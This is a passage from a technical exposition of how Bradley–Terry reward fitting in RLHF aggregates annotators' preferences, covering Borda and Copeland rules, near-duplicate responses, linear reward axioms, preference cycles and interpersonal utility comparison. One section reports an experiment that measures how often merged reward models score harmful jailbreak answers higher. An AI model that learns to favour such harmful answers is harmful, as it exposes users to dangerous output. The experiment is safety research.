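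The proof assumes that the loss has a finite minimum. If one response beats every rival every time, no finite reward is high enough for it. Developers can prevent this by adding a small penalty on large rewards, (λ/2) Σ r(y)². With uniform D, the penalty only adds a multiple of r(y) to the right-hand side, which still increases with r(y), so the ranking is the same. The assumption that responses are drawn independently matters more. If y is mostly compared with weak rivals and y′ with strong ones, their win rates are not comparable, and the fitted rewards need not rank them by win rate.

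The result is older than language models. *Systemic Testing on Bradley-Terry Model against Nonlinear Ranking Hierarchy* recounts that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised what is now the Bradley–Terry model in 1929 to rate chess players, and that Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for B(y) to Zermelo's paper and several later rediscoveries, all of which assumed that the comparisons came from a Bradley–Terry model. They credit Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, with the version closest to the one above. That version is useful here because it doesn't need this assumption, so it describes what the fit does when the model is wrong.

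In the running example the model is wrong, since the pooled probabilities form a cycle. Leaving out each response's comparison with itself, a beats b with probability 0.577 and c with probability 0.497, so its Borda score is 0.537. The fitted rewards, set to sum to zero, follow the scores:

| | Total points | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 0.537 | 0.099 |
| c | 3 | 0.488 | −0.032 |
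| b | 3 | 0.475 | −0.067 |

The ranking a, b, c would contradict only the 50.3% majority for c over a. The fit ranks c above b, so it also contradicts the 52.7% majority for b over c, because c does much better against a than b does. With a penalty weight β of 0.1 and a base policy that produces all three equally often, the optimal policy produces a with probability 0.68.

If the three annotators always chose according to their rankings, every response would have a Borda score of exactly one half. Response a leads only because their choices are noisy. Annotators choose more consistently when they care more, so the data contains some information about the strength of their preferences.

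### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the theorem to RLHF and extended it beyond differences between annotators. They define *hidden context* as any information that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward. This includes the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator was following, facts available to the annotator but not to the model, and passing lapses of judgment. Fitting the reward merges the different contexts by Borda count, whatever their source.

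Their experiment used a public dataset in which annotators judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model is not given the criterion used for each comparison. The researchers trained one reward model on each part of the data and one on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into a harmful answer. Each test pair had a safe response and a harmful one.

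| Training data | Harmful response scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A harmful answer to a jailbreak is often the more "helpful" one, and its helpfulness can outweigh its harm in the merged reward. Any average of the two criteria would risk this, so the experiment is evidence about merging in general more than about Borda.

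As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response instead of one number. The distribution is wide where hidden context matters. In one version, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in predicted reward on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution cut the failure rate of another version from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This is in effect a different aggregation rule, which comes close to giving the most critical view a veto. Such a rule is more attractive when the critical view concerns harm than when it is a matter of taste.

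### When the fit contradicts average reward

Suppose 60% of annotators favour y over y′ by 2 points and 40% favour y′ by 4. Across all annotators, y wins with probability 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536, so its fitted reward is 0.143 higher than that of y′. But the annotators' average reward is higher for y′, by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4. If β is 0.1 and the base policy is equally likely to produce either response, the optimal policy under the fitted reward produces y about 81% of the time.

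A stronger preference among the minority would barely change this. If they favoured y′ by 8 points instead of 4, the average would favour y′ by 2 points, but the pooled probability would only fall to 0.529, because the 40% already choose y′ almost every time.

To illustrate the problem, Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families, but a minority badly need to know about it. The trained reward favours leaving the grant out, even though mentioning it has the higher average value.

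The fit can disagree with the average even when every majority agrees with the average, so majority rule alone doesn't explain the trouble. In the five-annotator example of a failure of independence, three people rank a, b, c and the other two rank b, c, a. Suppose they choose without noise, and the three give a, b and c rewards of 10, 1 and 0, while the other two give them 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 6, 1.4 and 0.4, and every majority agrees with that order. The fit follows the Borda count, which puts b first, so it contradicts both the majorities and the averages. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that such cases exist.

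They also derive a formula that explains them. When choices are free of noise, a response's Borda score is its average percentile across the annotators' rankings. Three annotators rank response a first, so its percentile in their rankings is the same whether they give it 10 points or 2. Ignoring the size of the points has an advantage too, because it stops a few people with extreme views from deciding everything.

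The fitted ranking matches the ranking by average reward if annotators' deviations from each response's average are independent across responses and all follow the same well-behaved distribution. In effect, this requires every response to be equally divisive, which is plausible when annotators differ only through careless errors but implausible when the question is contested.

### Broad acceptability and bland answers

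An option needs to do reasonably well in many comparisons to get a good Borda score. In the five-annotator case, three people rank a first and two rank it last, while nobody ranks b last, and b wins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) presents the same profile as a vote on colours and calls the outcome counterintuitive, since three of the five voters prefer the losing colour to any other.

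Another experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues isolates the effect. Options lie on a line from 0 to 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its position on the line. At 0.8 and above, half the people value an option at twice its position and the other half value it at zero. The average value therefore rises steadily along the line, but the Borda score climbs to 0.9 just below the threshold and then drops to 0.45. The learned reward followed the Borda score closely.

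A rule of this kind can choose a divisive answer over a compromise. Suppose 55% of annotators rank a bold answer p first, a compromise m second and the opposite answer q last, and the other 45% rank them in reverse. If everyone chooses without noise, p scores 0.55 and m only 0.5, so the larger camp gets its favourite. Critics complain that such a rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Halpern and colleagues report this complaint and describe the Borda winner as the compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to. Both claims are too simple, because in this example 45% of annotators rank the winner last.

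With noisy choices, the result depends on how good the compromise is. Let each camp give its favourite 4 points and the opposite answer 0:

| Points for m from everyone | p | m | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.486 | 0.611 | 0.403 |
| 1 | 0.597 | 0.389 | 0.514 |

The compromise wins when everyone finds it nearly as good as their favourite, and comes last when they only tolerate it. The complaint about blandness is most convincing where a response delights some people, because the logistic function flattens out and their delight counts for little more than a clear preference would. That may be acceptable for medical advice to the general public, but it seems a real drawback for jokes or fiction.

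### Taking a majority vote first

Some developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which changes the voting rule. Every P(y, z) becomes 1 if the majority prefers y, 0 if it prefers z and 1/2 if there is a tie. The proof above still holds, but the average win rate is now the share of rivals that y beats by majority. Ranking by the number of majority wins is the *Copeland rule*, named after the mathematician Arthur Copeland.

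A response that beats every other by majority, called a *Condorcet winner*, always comes first under this rule. In the five-annotator case, a has two wins and b has one, so the order is a, b, c. However, a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. In the running example, each response has one win, so all three tie and a loses its lead.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens reward-model training in general to finding Copeland winners. That is right when training uses majority labels, but when the loss uses the pooled frequencies, the rule is Borda. An and colleagues confirmed the difference in experiments, where the ordinary loss failed to find Copeland winners when there were cycles or near-ties. Their smooth approximation to Copeland found the winner where a stable majority existed, but it was sensitive to small changes near ties.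 Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010) combine Zermelo's rating with a projection procedure, so that each option's share varies continuously with the preference scores but remains compatible with a majority principle.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, use the Copeland result to explain why training works in practice even though Borda violates the majority conditions of voting theory. Developers usually collect only one judgment of each pair, because a second would double the cost of annotation. Each recorded P(y, z) is then 0 or 1, so ordinary training coincides with Copeland. Xiao and colleagues prove that, with exactly one judgment per pair, the fitted reward puts a Condorcet winner first whenever the data contain one, and reproduces the whole majority ranking whenever such a ranking exists. They concede that this is "largely incidental", a by-product of saving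 money, and recommend an explicit majority vote where developers can afford several judgments per pair.

The theorem is correct, but it explains less than they suggest, because each "majority" in it consists of one person. In the example with five annotators, suppose one of them is chosen at random to judge each pair. Everyone prefers b to c, and a wins each of its two comparisons with probability 0.6. In the recorded data, b then beats both rivals 40% of the time, a does so 36% of the time, and the three responses form a cycle the other 24% of the time. So a comes first less often than b, even though a majority of the annotators prefers a to each of its rivals.

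The example generalizes because, if a random annotator judges each pair, each option's expected number of recorded wins is proportional to its Borda score in the population. One judgment per pair therefore gives a noisy sample of the Borda count, not of the Copeland rule. A real reward model also learns from many similar prompts, which presumably averages out much of the noise and brings it closer to Borda. If training on single judgments works well, the more likely reasons are that people often agree and that the Borda and majority winners are often the same.

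### Near-duplicate responses

If c is a paraphrase of b in the five-annotator example, adding c makes b the Borda winner. The Borda score violates independence in this way because it averages over whichever rivals the developers sampled.

Adding copies of a response z pulls every other response's Borda score towards its win probability against z. In the running example, b beats c with probability 0.527 and a beats c with probability 0.497, so copies of c help b and hurt a. If annotators choose between copies of c at random, adding five copies gives b a score of 0.512, a 0.508 and each version of c 0.497. Response b moves from last to first, although no annotator's preferences have changed. Even one copy, however close to the original, reduces the fitted gap between a and b from about 0.17 to 0.09.

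A majority vote on each pair doesn't help. One copy of c gives b a second majority win and leaves a with one.

Copies of a response affect the learned reward because annotators disagree. If the pooled probabilities followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the same reward would fit every pair perfectly, however often each response appeared. That assumption fails when the pool combines annotators with different rewards.

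*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines the missing property. The definition treats each response as a point in space, for instance by using an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. A method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that whenever developers add a response within ε of an existing one, the two receive rewards within δ of each other and no existing reward changes by more than δ. The definition rules out sampling error by assuming that the recorded shares equal the true pooled probabilities. The paper proves that the ordinary fit with a penalty on large rewards is not robust to approximate clones.

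Their remedy is to count crowded responses for less. The weight w(y) is the share of the whole space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other response in the data. The new loss is

L_w(r) = −Σ w(y) w(z) P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)².

Suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the responses are at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the last response is added at (0.9, 1), the weights of the first two fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The original gets 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395, because the copy is closer to the empty corner. Their combined weight is 0.42, close to the 0.375 the original had alone.

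The fitted reward now ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, in which a win over y counts in proportion to w(y). If a and b each get a third of the total weight and the six versions of c share the remaining third, the order in the running example is again a, c, b. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the reweighted fit is robust to approximate clones, as long as no annotator's reward changes abruptly between neighbouring points.

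They also tried it on the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the responses and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the ordinary loss, descriptions of romance had the highest average reward at first, but descriptions of art had the highest after the researchers added near-duplicates to the dataset. Adding them hardly changed the averages with the reweighted loss. The researchers acknowledge that the case is artificial. It shows that duplicates can change which kind of answer wins, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real datasets.

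Deciding what should count as similar is harder. Halpern and colleagues say the guarantee holds only relative to a fixed geometry, so developers no longer have to detect duplicates, but they do have to decide when two responses are close. An embedding may place "this drug is safe in pregnancy" next to "this drug is not safe in pregnancy" because they share nearly all their words. Annotators' rewards change abruptly between those two points, so the proof no longer applies.

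The choice of space also matters. Procaccia and colleagues used a high-dimensional cube in the experiment and found similar results with other spaces. But the weights measure volume, and most points in such a cube don't correspond to anything a person would write. A strange response with no neighbours can therefore receive a large weight, and beating it would then count for more than beating a sensible answer that the model often gives.

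## When one function must score every response

So far, each response has had its own score, which could change independently of the others. A real reward model can't work this way, because it has to score responses that no annotator has seen. It turns each response into a list of numbers, its *features*, and computes the reward from those. Raising the reward of one response then changes the rewards of others, and the model can violate even unanimity, which the Borda count always satisfies.

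### Annotators as directions

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, which they call *linear social choice*. Each response y has a vector φ(y) of k features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(y) = θ · φ(y) = θ₁φ₁(y) + … + θₖφₖ(y).

Training adjusts only the weights θ, which corresponds to freezing a language model's internal representation of the text and training one final layer on top of it. Each annotator also has a vector of weights and ranks responses by the resulting weighted sum. Doubling these weights leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the vector's direction matters. The farther a response lies in that direction, the higher the annotator ranks it.

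A linear reward can produce only some rankings. If the only feature is length and three responses have lengths 0, 1 and 2, a positive weight ranks the longest first and a negative weight ranks the shortest first. The other four rankings are impossible. More features allow more rankings, and k features are enough for every ranking of k + 1 responses, barring coincidences such as three feature vectors lying on one line. Large reward models have thousands of features, but they must score far more responses than that.

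### How the fit reverses a unanimous preference

A failure can occur with only four responses and three annotators. Annotators 1 and 2 have the direction (1, 4), and annotator 3 has the direction (−1, 0). Each annotator compares every pair of responses once and chooses without noise.

| | Features | Score for annotators 1 and 2 | Score for annotator 3 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.87 |
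| v | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.53 |
| w | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.0024 |

All three annotators prefer z to w, but the Bradley–Terry fit gives z the lower reward. The fitted weights are about (0.337, 0.195), and z would score higher than w only if the second weight were more than twice the first.

It isn't because of the other five pairs. Annotators split two to one on each of them, and a two-to-one split fits best with a reward gap of log 2, or 0.693. The weights can't produce that gap for u over v, v over w and u over w all at once, so the best fit is a compromise among the three. Once the rewards of u and v are set, both weights are fixed, so the reward of z can't be adjusted separately. The pair z and w has little effect on the weights, because the two responses have such similar features that even a large change in the weights barely changes the gap between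 their rewards.

Ge and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Consider any method that minimises

Σ n(y, y′) · ℓ(r(y′) − r(y)),

where n(y, y′) is the number of annotators who prefer y to y′, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. Suppose that the loss function ℓ takes some value below ℓ(0), and that it is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. Then there are responses and annotators for which the fitted linear reward violates unanimity. The Bradley–Terry loss, with ℓ(t) = log(1 + eᵗ), meets these conditions. The method also fails *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the reward to reproduce the majority ranking whenever there is one and some linear reward can produce it. In the example, the majority ranking is u, v, z, w, which is also the ranking of annotators 1 and 2. (The published proof gives one annotator a direction that doesn't produce the stated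 ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out an error in the proof and say that it can be corrected. A different direction for that annotator is enough.)

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to limits on the size of the weights. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction increases the loss, so disputed pairs keep the weights small. The fit then uses its limited weight where it reduces the loss most, on common comparisons and pairs with very different features. An explicit limit on the size of θ can have the same effect even with a single annotator, preventing the fit from reproducing that annotator's ranking. Without the limit, the fit could match the ranking completely by scaling up the weights.

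The reversal in the example is tiny. With β at 0.1 and a base policy that produces z and w equally often, the optimal policy produces z about 2% less often than w. Moving z farther from w in the same direction gives the pair more influence on the fit, which ranks the pair correctly once z is beyond about (−0.08, 0.04). In a dataset with many more disputed comparisons, z could be farther from w and still be ranked below it.

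Large groups of annotators also rarely agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore apply the model to written principles, treating "be helpful" and "be harmless" as two annotators. With only a few principles, one of two responses will often be better on all of them, and a reward that scores the other higher is hard to defend.

### Rules that respect unanimity

One natural fix is to penalise the reward only when it contradicts a majority, instead of counting every annotator. Ge and colleagues prove that this achieves pairwise majority consistency but can still violate unanimity, as can every linear rule that depends only on which response wins each majority vote.

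The proof uses nine responses with four features. Eight of them have 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the rest. The ninth has 1/5 on all four features and beats each of the others by majority. A linear reward gives the ninth response a fifth of the sum of the weights. If any weight is nonzero, this is less than the largest absolute value of the weights, which is the reward of one of the other eight. So every such reward ranks some other response above the ninth. For any response ranked above it, there are five annotators who produce the same majorities but all prefer the ninth. A rule that uses only the majorities can't detect this unanimous preference.

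They instead propose a rule called *leximax Copeland subject to PO*, where PO stands for Pareto optimality, another name for unanimity. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it goes through the remaining responses from most majority wins to fewest, and takes the first one that some linear reward can put there while respecting the places already filled and every unanimous preference. Each check can be done with a linear program, and ranking m responses takes at most about m² of them. The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also puts first any response that most annotators rank first, and a response in first place stays there if an annotator moves it up their ranking. In the example, the rule produces the ranking u, v, z, w.

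One drawback of the rule is that two groups can produce the same ranking separately but a different one when combined, which violates a condition close to the one Maskin uses to single out the Borda count. A more serious problem for training is that the rule determines only a ranking, while the policy depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. For example, the weights (0.1, 0.4) and (1, 4) both rank the responses u, v, z, w. With β at 0.1 and equal base probabilities, the optimal policy favours u over v by 2.7 to 1 under the first pair of weights and by about 22,000 to 1 under the second. Developers would need some other principle to choose between the two pairs.

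The rule also assumes that, for each annotator, some linear reward reproduces their ranking. Without this assumption, there may be no linear reward that respects every unanimous preference, in which case the rule returns nothing. Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption. They add a separate correction to each response's reward and make the total correction as small as possible, while requiring the corrected rewards to respect all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as any cycles allow. Because the corrections don't apply to new responses, developers using a second version keep only the linear part of the reward. This version also penalises the linear part for each comparison it would get wrong without the corrections.

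They tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for groups of people to deliberate over. Five people ranked four statements on each question. They sampled 500 questions at a time and represented each statement with 768 features.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry fit | 2.24% | 22.71% |
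| Second version, linear part only | 0.44% | 1.72% |

In theory, an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit would reverse no unanimous preferences, so the 2.24% suggests that the problem occurs in real data, though only occasionally. The large difference on majorities is less informative because the new method directly optimises agreement with the same comparisons used to evaluate it. This difference therefore doesn't show that the method would rank new statements better.

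### Richer models and better-spread comparisons

Unanimity can still fail when the reward is more flexible than a linear function. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree in the features, even with only two features and three annotators. They place the responses so that a linear reward already gives the best compromise on the disputed pairs, and include enough responses that no other polynomial of the same degree gives the same scores. The extra flexibility therefore doesn't help, and the linear reward gets wrong a nearby pair on which all the annotators agree. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights, and conjecture that it extends to deeper networks.

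These proofs fix the model's size first, then choose a set of responses on which it fails. A polynomial of degree 2 fails on a set of 8 responses, and one of degree 10 fails on a set of 112. For any given set of responses, a flexible enough model avoids the problem. The theorems therefore show that no fixed size is safe for every dataset, but not that large reward models often reverse unanimous preferences.

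The alternative is to change the data. For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy consider an ideal case where the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. If at least two annotators have different directions, a large class of convex losses, including Bradley–Terry, then respects unanimity, even for comparisons that are not in the data. With such data, each annotator's loss falls as θ turns towards that annotator's direction. If θ violated a unanimous preference, it could be turned closer to every annotator's direction at once, reducing everyone's loss, so it would not be the best fit.

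Developers can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference in features by its length before computing the loss. In the example above, this gives weights of about (−0.40, 2.02). Response z now gets a higher reward than w, as everyone wants. But v gets 1.62 and u only 1.22, although two of the three annotators prefer u. The adjustment makes a comparison of two near-duplicates count as much as any other, which is the opposite of making crowded responses count less.

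Evenly spread directions are harder to achieve, and may require reweighting or new comparisons. Both conditions matter, since unanimity can fail with evenly spread directions if the lengths vary. Even when both hold, pairwise majority consistency can fail. (Dong and colleagues misread Hollender and Kraiczy as restoring both conditions.) Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that pairwise majority consistency is worth having here. If annotators are split between two directions, it forces the reward to jump from one to the other when the larger group changes, while a gradual shift may be preferable.

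### When any reward can fit the pooled data

Nasipuri and colleagues also give an exact test of whether a linear reward can satisfy a set of preferences. For each preference, the test subtracts the features of the rejected response from those of the preferred one. A suitable reward exists unless some weighted sum of these differences is zero, with weights that are non-negative and not all zero. For example, if people prefer the middle of the three responses of lengths 0, 1 and 2 to the longest, and the longest to the shortest, the differences are −1 and 2. Twice the first plus the second is zero, so no linear reward can satisfy both preferences.

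In a Condorcet cycle, the differences φ(a) − φ(b), φ(b) − φ(c) and φ(c) − φ(a) add up to zero whatever the features are, so better features can fix the first kind of conflict but never a cycle.

A reward that reproduces the pooled probabilities themselves has to pass a stricter test. Suppose that every pooled win probability P(y, z) lies strictly between 0 and 1, and write its log-odds as

W(y, z) = log(P(y, z) / (1 − P(y, z))).

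A reward fits every pair exactly if and only if

W(x, y) + W(y, z) + W(z, x) = 0 for every three responses x, y and z.

If a reward r fits, each W is a difference of two rewards, and these differences cancel around any cycle. Conversely, we can choose any response o and define r(y) = W(y, o). The condition for y, z and o gives W(y, z) = W(y, o) − W(z, o) = r(y) − r(z), so r fits every pair. W therefore also sums to zero around longer cycles.

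In the running example, the log-odds of a over b, b over c and c over a are 0.311, 0.109 and 0.013, which sum to 0.43. The best-fitting reward subtracts about 0.144 from each, leaving gaps of 0.167, −0.035 and −0.131, so it scores c above b and a above c.

The test can fail even without a Condorcet cycle. Suppose 60% of annotators give three responses rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the other 40% give them 0, 1 and 2. The larger group wins every pairwise vote, so there is no cycle, but the log-odds sum to 0.064 instead of zero. Without a cycle, some reward function always agrees with every majority, but there may be none that also reproduces the majorities' sizes.

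In the running example, the test also needs much less data than it takes to detect the slim majority for c over a. About 260 comparisons of each pair would put the sum two standard errors above zero, but most datasets contain far fewer for any pair.

### How likely cycles are

If annotators rank responses completely at random, some cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, any three given responses form a cycle with probability 12/216, or 1/18. If n responses are split into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the chance that none of them is cyclic is (17/18) to the power n/3. The chance of a cycle is therefore at least 43% with 30 responses and 99.7% with 300.

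For the Luce model, Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound of the form 1 − e^(−poly(n)), where poly(n) is a positive polynomial in n. The proof assumes at least three annotators, each of whom independently draws a complete, strict ranking.

They also estimate the chance that a Condorcet winner exists, which matters because a cycle among poor responses does no harm if one good response beats them all. When the Luce weights stay within fixed bounds, the chance falls with the number of responses n, roughly as n^(−1/2) for three annotators and n^(−2/3) for five, and the rate approaches 1/n for large panels. So with three annotators, multiplying the number of responses by 100 makes a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely.

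Bounding the weights is a strong assumption because it means that no response is overwhelmingly better or worse than the rest. A language model can easily produce a hundred responses, most of them clearly worse than the best few. The results also give little information about the handful of responses that developers usually compare for one prompt.

### What coarse features hide

Features also determine which conflicts a reward model can detect. Dong and colleagues make this precise by splitting the loss in two. Let L⋆ be the lowest possible loss, which requires predicting every pooled probability exactly. Let P_φ(y, z) be the average of the pooled probabilities over all pairs of responses that the features can't distinguish from y and z. For any reward that depends only on the features,

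L(r) − L⋆ = E[KL(P ‖ P_φ)] + E[KL(P_φ ‖ σ(r(y) − r(z)))].

E averages over prompts and pairs of responses. The first term, the *embedding loss*, measures the detail that the features discard. The second, the *agreement cost*, measures how badly the reward fits what is left. The split is exact because the reward gives the same prediction for all pairs that the features can't distinguish, so the second term depends only on those pairs' average probability.

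In the running example, the best reward for each set of features has the following average excess loss per comparison of two different responses.

| Features | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguish a, b and c | 0 | 0.00257 | 0.00257 |
| Can't tell b from c | 0.00265 | 0 | 0.00265 |
| Can't tell any apart | 0.00447 | 0 | 0.00447 |

Merging b and c hides the conflict but slightly raises the total loss. A low agreement cost is therefore weak evidence that annotators agree. The reward model may be unable to detect what they disagree about.

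Dong and colleagues measured both terms on Jester (joke ratings), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgments of conversations with language models). They computed features with a pretrained text encoder, varied how many they used, and fitted one score to each group of responses that the features couldn't distinguish. As the number of features grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose on all three datasets, in line with the theory.

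The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, probably because of imperfect fitting. This is a practical reason to limit their number, but it isn't evidence of a limit on what a scalar reward can represent.

Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the agreement cost, based on the squared cycle sums. The proof assumes that the reward's log-odds for a pair are never further from zero than the pooled log-odds, which they call a mild condition. The best-fitting reward in the running example violates it, because the pooled log-odds between a and c are only 0.013, in favour of c, while the fitted reward scores a above c by 0.131.

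The agreement cost includes any error that comes from the form of the reward function, as well as disagreement between people. In the example with u, v, w and z, the features distinguish all four responses, so the embedding loss is zero. The error of ranking w above z therefore counts towards the agreement cost, even though all three annotators agree that z is better.

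## Comparing how much different people care

Response a has the highest total in the running example only because adding the points compares how strong different annotators' preferences are. In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could support such a comparison. Arrow agreed, so he allowed only rankings as input.

### Sen's way out of Arrow's theorem

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen kept Arrow's other conditions but let each person give every option a number. These numbers may contain less information than they seem to, so Sen required the group ranking to stay the same whenever the numbers change but the real information in them does not. A rule that has to ignore more of these changes has less information to use when ranking the options.

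Knowing how strongly each annotator prefers one option to another isn't enough to avoid Arrow's theorem. Suppose each annotator's rewards have their own unit and zero point. The rule must then give the same ranking if any annotator's rewards change from r to kr + m, where k is positive and both k and m can differ between annotators. Under the independence condition, the group ranking of a and b depends only on the rewards for a and b. If annotator 1 gives them 3 and 1, those rewards could just as well be 1 and 0, or 99 and 98. Any two different numbers can be changed this way into any other two in the same order, so only the order matters and Arrow's theorem applies again. Avoiding the theorem requires some way to compare rewards between people.

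| What is comparable | Changes the rule must ignore | A question that makes sense | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Separate unit and zero for each person | Does annotator 1 prefer a to b by more than b to c? | None |
| Levels | One increasing transformation, the same for everyone | Is annotator 1 worse off with b than annotator 2 is with c? | Max-min |
| Units | One common change of unit, separate zeros | Does annotator 1 gain more from a switch than annotator 2 loses? | Sum |
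| Both | One common change of unit and zero | Both of the last two | Either |

The *max-min rule* ranks each response by the lowest reward that anyone gives it. A refinement, *leximin*, breaks ties by the second-lowest reward, then the third, and so on. Both require comparing who is worse off, but not by how much. Ranking by the sum of rewards requires comparing only the sizes of people's gains and losses, because adding a constant to all of one annotator's rewards raises every response's total equally.

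### The case for adding rewards

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for summing people's utilities. He assumed that each person's preferences over all lotteries on a set of options, and society's, follow the usual axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. He proved that social utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant.

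We can see why by listing the expected utilities each lottery gives to the individuals. Social utility depends only on this list, because two lotteries with the same list leave everyone indifferent. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages both their lists and their social utilities. The only functions that preserve all such averages are weighted sums plus a constant. If society also prefers whatever everyone prefers, we can choose nonnegative weights.

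A policy is a lottery over responses, so the theorem seems to fit language models well. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites it to justify considering only weighted sums of people's utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling annotator 2's weight in the running example changes the totals to 4, 5 and 4, so b wins.

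Sen and, later, the economist John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's utilities only represent choices between lotteries and need not measure well-being. If someone is indifferent between b for certain and an even chance of a or c, their utility for b is halfway between the other two. But they may find b almost as good as a and enjoy gambling. Bradley–Terry rewards may not even represent choices between lotteries, because they measure how consistently people choose between two definite responses. Read as utilities, annotator 1's rewards of 3, 1 and 0 imply a preference for an even mix of a and c over b, but nobody asked annotator 1 about mixtures.

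Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967. Suppose one of two equally deserving people can receive a benefit. An equally weighted sum gives the same score to choosing the first person and to tossing a coin, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. Diamond concluded that society's preferences need not follow the expected-utility axioms even if each individual's do. His objection matters when choosing between a policy that always favours one group and one that varies its responses.

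Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers derived the rule of adding up utilities without using lotteries in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977). They assumed at least three options, unrestricted domain, independence, equal treatment of people and a strong form of unanimity. This form of unanimity requires the group to be indifferent if everyone is, and to prefer a change that benefits someone and harms nobody. If units of utility can be compared between people but levels cannot, the only rule that meets these conditions ranks options by total utility.

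Under these conditions, comparing two responses depends only on their two lists of rewards, and shuffling the rewards within one list makes no difference. For example, the rewards (4, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 2) both total 4. Sorting each list gives (0, 0, 4) and (1, 1, 2). Subtracting the smaller entry in each position from both lists then gives (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0). This doesn't affect the comparison, because it only shifts each person's zero point. Sorting and subtracting once more gives (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which are the same list shuffled, so the rule must tie the two responses.

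The same steps work for any two lists with equal totals. If one total is larger, adding an equal share of the difference to each entry in the other list produces a tie. Everyone prefers this improved response to the original, so the response with the larger total must win.

This argument depends on not knowing who is worse off. The sum is the only option left when people's welfare levels can't be compared, but the argument gives no ethical reason to ignore those levels when they can be.

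### Comparisons leave each annotator's zero open

Because Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on reward gaps, comparisons fix each annotator's reward only up to an added constant, however many comparisons there are. The max-min rule depends on these constants:

| | Lowest reward for a | Lowest for b | Lowest for c | Max-min winner | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards as given | 0 | 0 | 0 | Three-way tie | a |
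| Add 1 to annotator 1's rewards | 0 | 0 | 1 | c | a |
| Add 1 to annotator 2's rewards | 1 | 0 | 0 | a | a |
| Add 1 to annotator 3's rewards | 0 | 1 | 0 | b | a |

Any of the three responses can win, though no comparison changes. The sum picks a every time.

The problem remains when the policy can randomize between responses. With the rewards as given, the policy with the highest minimum expected reward produces a, b and c with probabilities 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42, and gives each annotator an expected reward of 1.08. Adding 1 to annotator 1's rewards changes these probabilities to 0, 0.33 and 0.67. Adding 1 to annotator 2's rewards instead changes them to 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

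Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove a general result of this kind for rules that combine different people's rewards for one response into a single number. If a rule gives the same ordering of responses for all rewards that fit the observed choices, it must be a weighted sum plus a constant. This excludes both max-min and *Nash welfare*, the product of people's rewards.

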